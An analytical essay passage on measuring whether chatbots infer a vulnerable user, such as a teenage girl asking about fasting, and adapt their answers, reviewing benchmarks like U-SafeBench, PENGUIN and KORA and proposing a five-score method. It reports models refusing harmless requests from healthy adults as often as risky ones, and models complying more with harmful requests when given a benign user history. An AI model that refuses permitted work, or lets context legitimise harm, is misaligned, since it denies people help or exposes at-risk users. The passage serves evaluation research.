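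Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, they could compile a profile from what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers with and without this profile, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or below as high-risk.

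Depending on the country, 25% to 26% of the conversations rated low-risk became high-risk once the judge saw the profile, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Ratings changed most for conversations about fitness, where 28–38% were high-risk without the profile and 55–68% with it. For example, heavy lifting is safe for most people but can injure someone who has had surgery.

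In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually mentioned the relevant condition, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user but added no warning or referral. If the user had mentioned the condition in the same conversation, the omission looks like a failure of use. If the user had mentioned it months earlier, ChatGPT may never have received it, because a profile could draw on anything the user had typed since December 2022. Rating these two groups of cases separately would show how many failures came from missing information.

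### Tests that tell the model who is asking

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) removes the need for inference by giving models the user's profile. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, contains 157 profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 requests that are risky for a user with a particular profile. In one example, which is close to the fasting question, someone with an eating disorder asks how long a person can go without eating. Another 429 requests come with a harmless profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record.

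A model's safety score is the share of risky requests it refuses, and its helpfulness score is the share of harmless ones it fulfils. The 18 models averaged 18.6% for safety and 81.6% for helpfulness. They therefore refused 18.6% of risky requests and 18.4% of harmless ones, so on average they were about as likely to refuse a user at risk as to refuse a healthy adult.

The researchers also had 15 of the models list what they should avoid telling this user before answering. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often each model refused users at risk than healthy adults.

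| Model | Refuses users at risk | Refuses healthy adults | Difference | Difference after listing what to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% | +33.3 | +58.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.4% | 5.1% | +13.3 | +31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% | +11.9 | +23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.2% | 35.7% | +10.5 | +6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 8.2% | −0.8 | +14.2 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 17.2% | 38.0% | −20.8 | −13.9 |

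The model wrote everything in the list itself, so when the list helped, as it did with GPT-4o-mini, the model must have had relevant knowledge that it wasn't using. The list didn't help every model, and these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The differences are approximate because the two sets of requests may cover different topics. Gemma refused 62.9% of requests about illegal and unethical activity but 0.1% of those that threatened physical health. If the harmless set contains more requests of the first kind, that alone could make Gemma seem stricter with healthy adults.

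U-SafeBench also gives credit only for refusal. A reply that gave the girl few numbers and asked how she had been eating could count as unsafe if the judge decided it fulfilled her request. Some of the rules are also debatable. For example, the benchmark classifies a request to buy margarita ingredients as risky when the user has depression, but many people would think a shopping assistant shouldn't refuse it.

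PENGUIN, another benchmark, allows for better answers than a refusal. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions from 14,000 scenarios about matters such as health, money and relationships, with and without a profile of the user. GPT-4o, which was given the profile in both cases, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for attention to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. The average score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 when the models were given the profile. The user's emotional state and mental health were among the most useful of the single facts tested.

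The KORA benchmark makes a similar comparison for children. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (2026), Herlin reports that the models failed nearly half of the scenarios on average. When the system prompt gave the child's age, every model improved, by 26 points on average. Herlin concludes that models already know how to behave differently with children but don't do so by default.

According to KORA's documentation, each test is a three-turn conversation with a simulated child, and the default version leaves the child's age out of the system prompt. The child may still hint at her age in what she writes. A failure in the default version could therefore mean that there was no cue, that the model missed one, or that it recognised a child but did not adapt its answer.

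None of these benchmarks measures inference separately from use. KIDBench varies the cues but does not separately measure whether the model inferred that a child was asking. Fan and colleagues asked models to recognise the risk to older users but did not compare stated cues with implicit ones.

### Five scores for one model

Researchers can separate the possible causes of a bad answer by testing the same model on several versions of each item. The versions of the fasting question could look like this.

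| Score | What the model receives | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| K (knowledge) | A neutral question, such as why long fasts are more dangerous for teenagers | The answer is correct |
| I (inference) | The fasting question with implicit cues, and a request to describe the likely user | The description fits the girl |
| U (user stated) | The fasting question with a direct statement of who she is | The answer suits the girl |
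| D (default) | The bare fasting question | The answer would suit the girl |
| S (subtle cues) | The fasting question with the same implicit cues, and nothing else | The answer suits the girl |

D measures how often the girl would get a suitable answer by default. A low D is not a fault, because the model has no reason to think that she is asking.

Suppose the model used every correct inference as well as it uses a direct statement, and gave its default answer whenever its inference failed. Then S would be about

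I × U + (1 − I) × D

In an invented example, a model scores I = 0.70, U = 0.90 and D = 0.30. Out of 100 items, it identifies the user in 70 and answers 90% of those suitably, which gives 63 suitable answers. In the other 30, it gives its default answer, which is suitable 30% of the time and adds 9 more. The total is 72 out of 100, so the predicted S is 0.72.

Suppose the observed S is 0.50, which is 0.40 below U, the score the model gets when it is told who is asking. The model would score 0.72 if it used every correct inference, so failed inference explains 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 of the shortfall. The other 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22 comes from correct inferences that the model did not use.

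The same scores give an estimate of how often the model acts on what it infers:

(S − D) / (I × (U − D)) = 0.20 / 0.42 ≈ 0.48

The model uses a little under half of its correct inferences, which affects what developers should fix first. Perfect use without any better inference would raise S from 0.50 to 0.72. Perfect inference without any better use would raise it only to about 0.59, because the model would still fail to use about half of the new inferences. The 0.18 is how much failed inference would lower S in a model that used everything it inferred, so a developer who improved only inference would gain less.

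K helps to explain the failures that remain when the prompt states the user's situation. If U is 0.90, ten answers in 100 are unsuitable. If K is 0.95 and each item depends on one fact, missing knowledge can account for at most five of those ten. In the rest, the model either applied a bad rule or did not use the stated situation.

Researchers could also use K to test directly whether knowing the world and judging the user improve together. They could run all five versions on many models and check whether those with higher K also have higher I and use more of what they infer. A single overall safety score would combine knowledge, inference and use, which this test needs to keep separate.

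### What the calculation assumes

The formula uses the model's answer to a direct question about the user to estimate what the model infers when nobody asks, but the question may itself prompt the inference. If the model identifies the user only 50% of the time without being asked, the predicted S falls to 0.60. Failed inference then explains 0.30 of the shortfall, and failure to use the inference explains only 0.10. A general reminder to consider who might be asking, with no mention of age, would help to check this, as would a probe that is more accurate than a word-count baseline.

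The error can also go the other way, because consumer chatbots often declined to estimate a child's age, and a refusal lowers I even if the model has recognised the child. An S well above the prediction would suggest that the model was using information it hadn't reported.

The formula also assumes that a failed inference leaves the answer no worse than the default. A model that confidently mistakes the girl for an adult may be less careful than one that has no idea who is asking. Wrong inferences would then cause some of what looks like non-use.

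Applying the formula to averages can also mislead. Suppose the cues are obvious in half of the items, where I is 1.0 and D is 0.5, and subtle in the other half, where I is 0.4 and D is 0.1. U is 0.9 throughout. The averages are the same as before, but the correct prediction is 0.66 instead of 0.72. Researchers should collect repeated answers to each item, apply the formula to each item separately, and then average the results. They also need several hundred items, because with 100, chance alone could move a score of 0.50 by about 0.10 in either direction.

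The versions must differ only in what they reveal about the user. If the hints also mention that she felt faint yesterday, the other versions need that detail too. The direct statement should come from the user, not the system prompt, so that it doesn't also act as an instruction. A careful answer can be right even when the user probably isn't the girl, so researchers should ask the model for a probability as well as its best guess.

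### Checking that the model isn't careful with everyone

A model that gives everybody the careful answer could score 0.90 on U, D and S, and so show no shortfall. Each item therefore also needs a matched adult user, and the grader must judge the answers given to that adult by what suits an adult. Published child-safety tests mostly lack this comparison. KORA made part of it in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* (2026), which tested 11 apps and compared a minor's account with an adult's when checking settings and other features. However, the test conversations had only simulated children as users, and 47% of those conversations received a failing grade.

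The matched adults make it possible to penalise needless restriction. Let R be the share of adults who get the careful answer when the full facts would suit them better. A combined score could then be

S − c × R

where *c* is the cost of restricting the adults compared with the benefit of protecting the girls. In the fasting table, the careful answer costs the man 3 points and saves the girl 95. If girls like her make up 5% of the people who ask about fasting, *c* is (0.95 × 3) / (0.05 × 95), or 0.6.

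Suppose one chatbot gives the careful answer to 90% of the girls and 90% of the adults. It scores 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36. Another gives it to 60% of the girls and 10% of the adults. It scores higher, at 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54, even though it protects fewer girls. If girls made up 10% of those asking, *c* would fall to about 0.28 and the first chatbot would score higher, by 0.64 to 0.57. If the chatbots refused instead of giving a careful answer, each restricted man would lose 10 points, and *c* would be 2.0 with girls making up 5% of those asking. Since the ranking depends on who uses the product and how one weighs the harms, researchers should also publish S and R separately.

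### Cues that run against stereotype

A model can score well on inference (I) by treating spelling mistakes as a sign of childhood. To catch shortcuts like this, the test should include users who fit the usual pattern and users who don't, such as children who write formally, adults who write halting English and a man with an eating disorder. If a model recognises 95% of the children who write childishly and 25% of those who write formally, its average of 60% hides that it relies mostly on writing style.

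Gender can distort a test in the same way. *Adaptive Capitulation* acknowledges that the gendered associations of its requests may have affected how vulnerable the user seemed to the models. It proposes either stating the user's gender or balancing gendered cues across conditions. Balancing would test inference better, because the model would still have to work out who is asking.

Information about a user can also make a model less careful than it should be. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) introduces a test that gives a harmful request to a system that remembers harmless conversations about the user's life. This history can make the request seem legitimate. Some items should therefore ask for help that nobody should get, both with and without a harmless user history. Any increase in compliance when the history is present is a failure, because the right answer is the same either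 way.

### Long conversations

Cues are easier to read together in a single message than scattered among questions about homework. Researchers can test both arrangements with identical cues, and vary how many unrelated turns separate the last cue from the question about fasting. They should measure I just after each cue and again at the end of the conversation. If I has fallen by the end, the model can no longer identify the user as well or no longer has the earlier messages. If I stays steady while S falls, the model can still identify her when asked but uses that inference less in its answers.

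Existing tools can do part of this. KORA's software can continue recorded conversations beyond three turns with the same model, so researchers can compare the grades before and after. apgard, which built a test of teenagers' mental wellbeing on KORA's software, planned to release a benchmark in late 2026 that tracks signs of risk over time. Longer conversations need matched adults for comparison too, because otherwise a chatbot that grows more cautious with every turn would seem to be getting better at recognising the girl.
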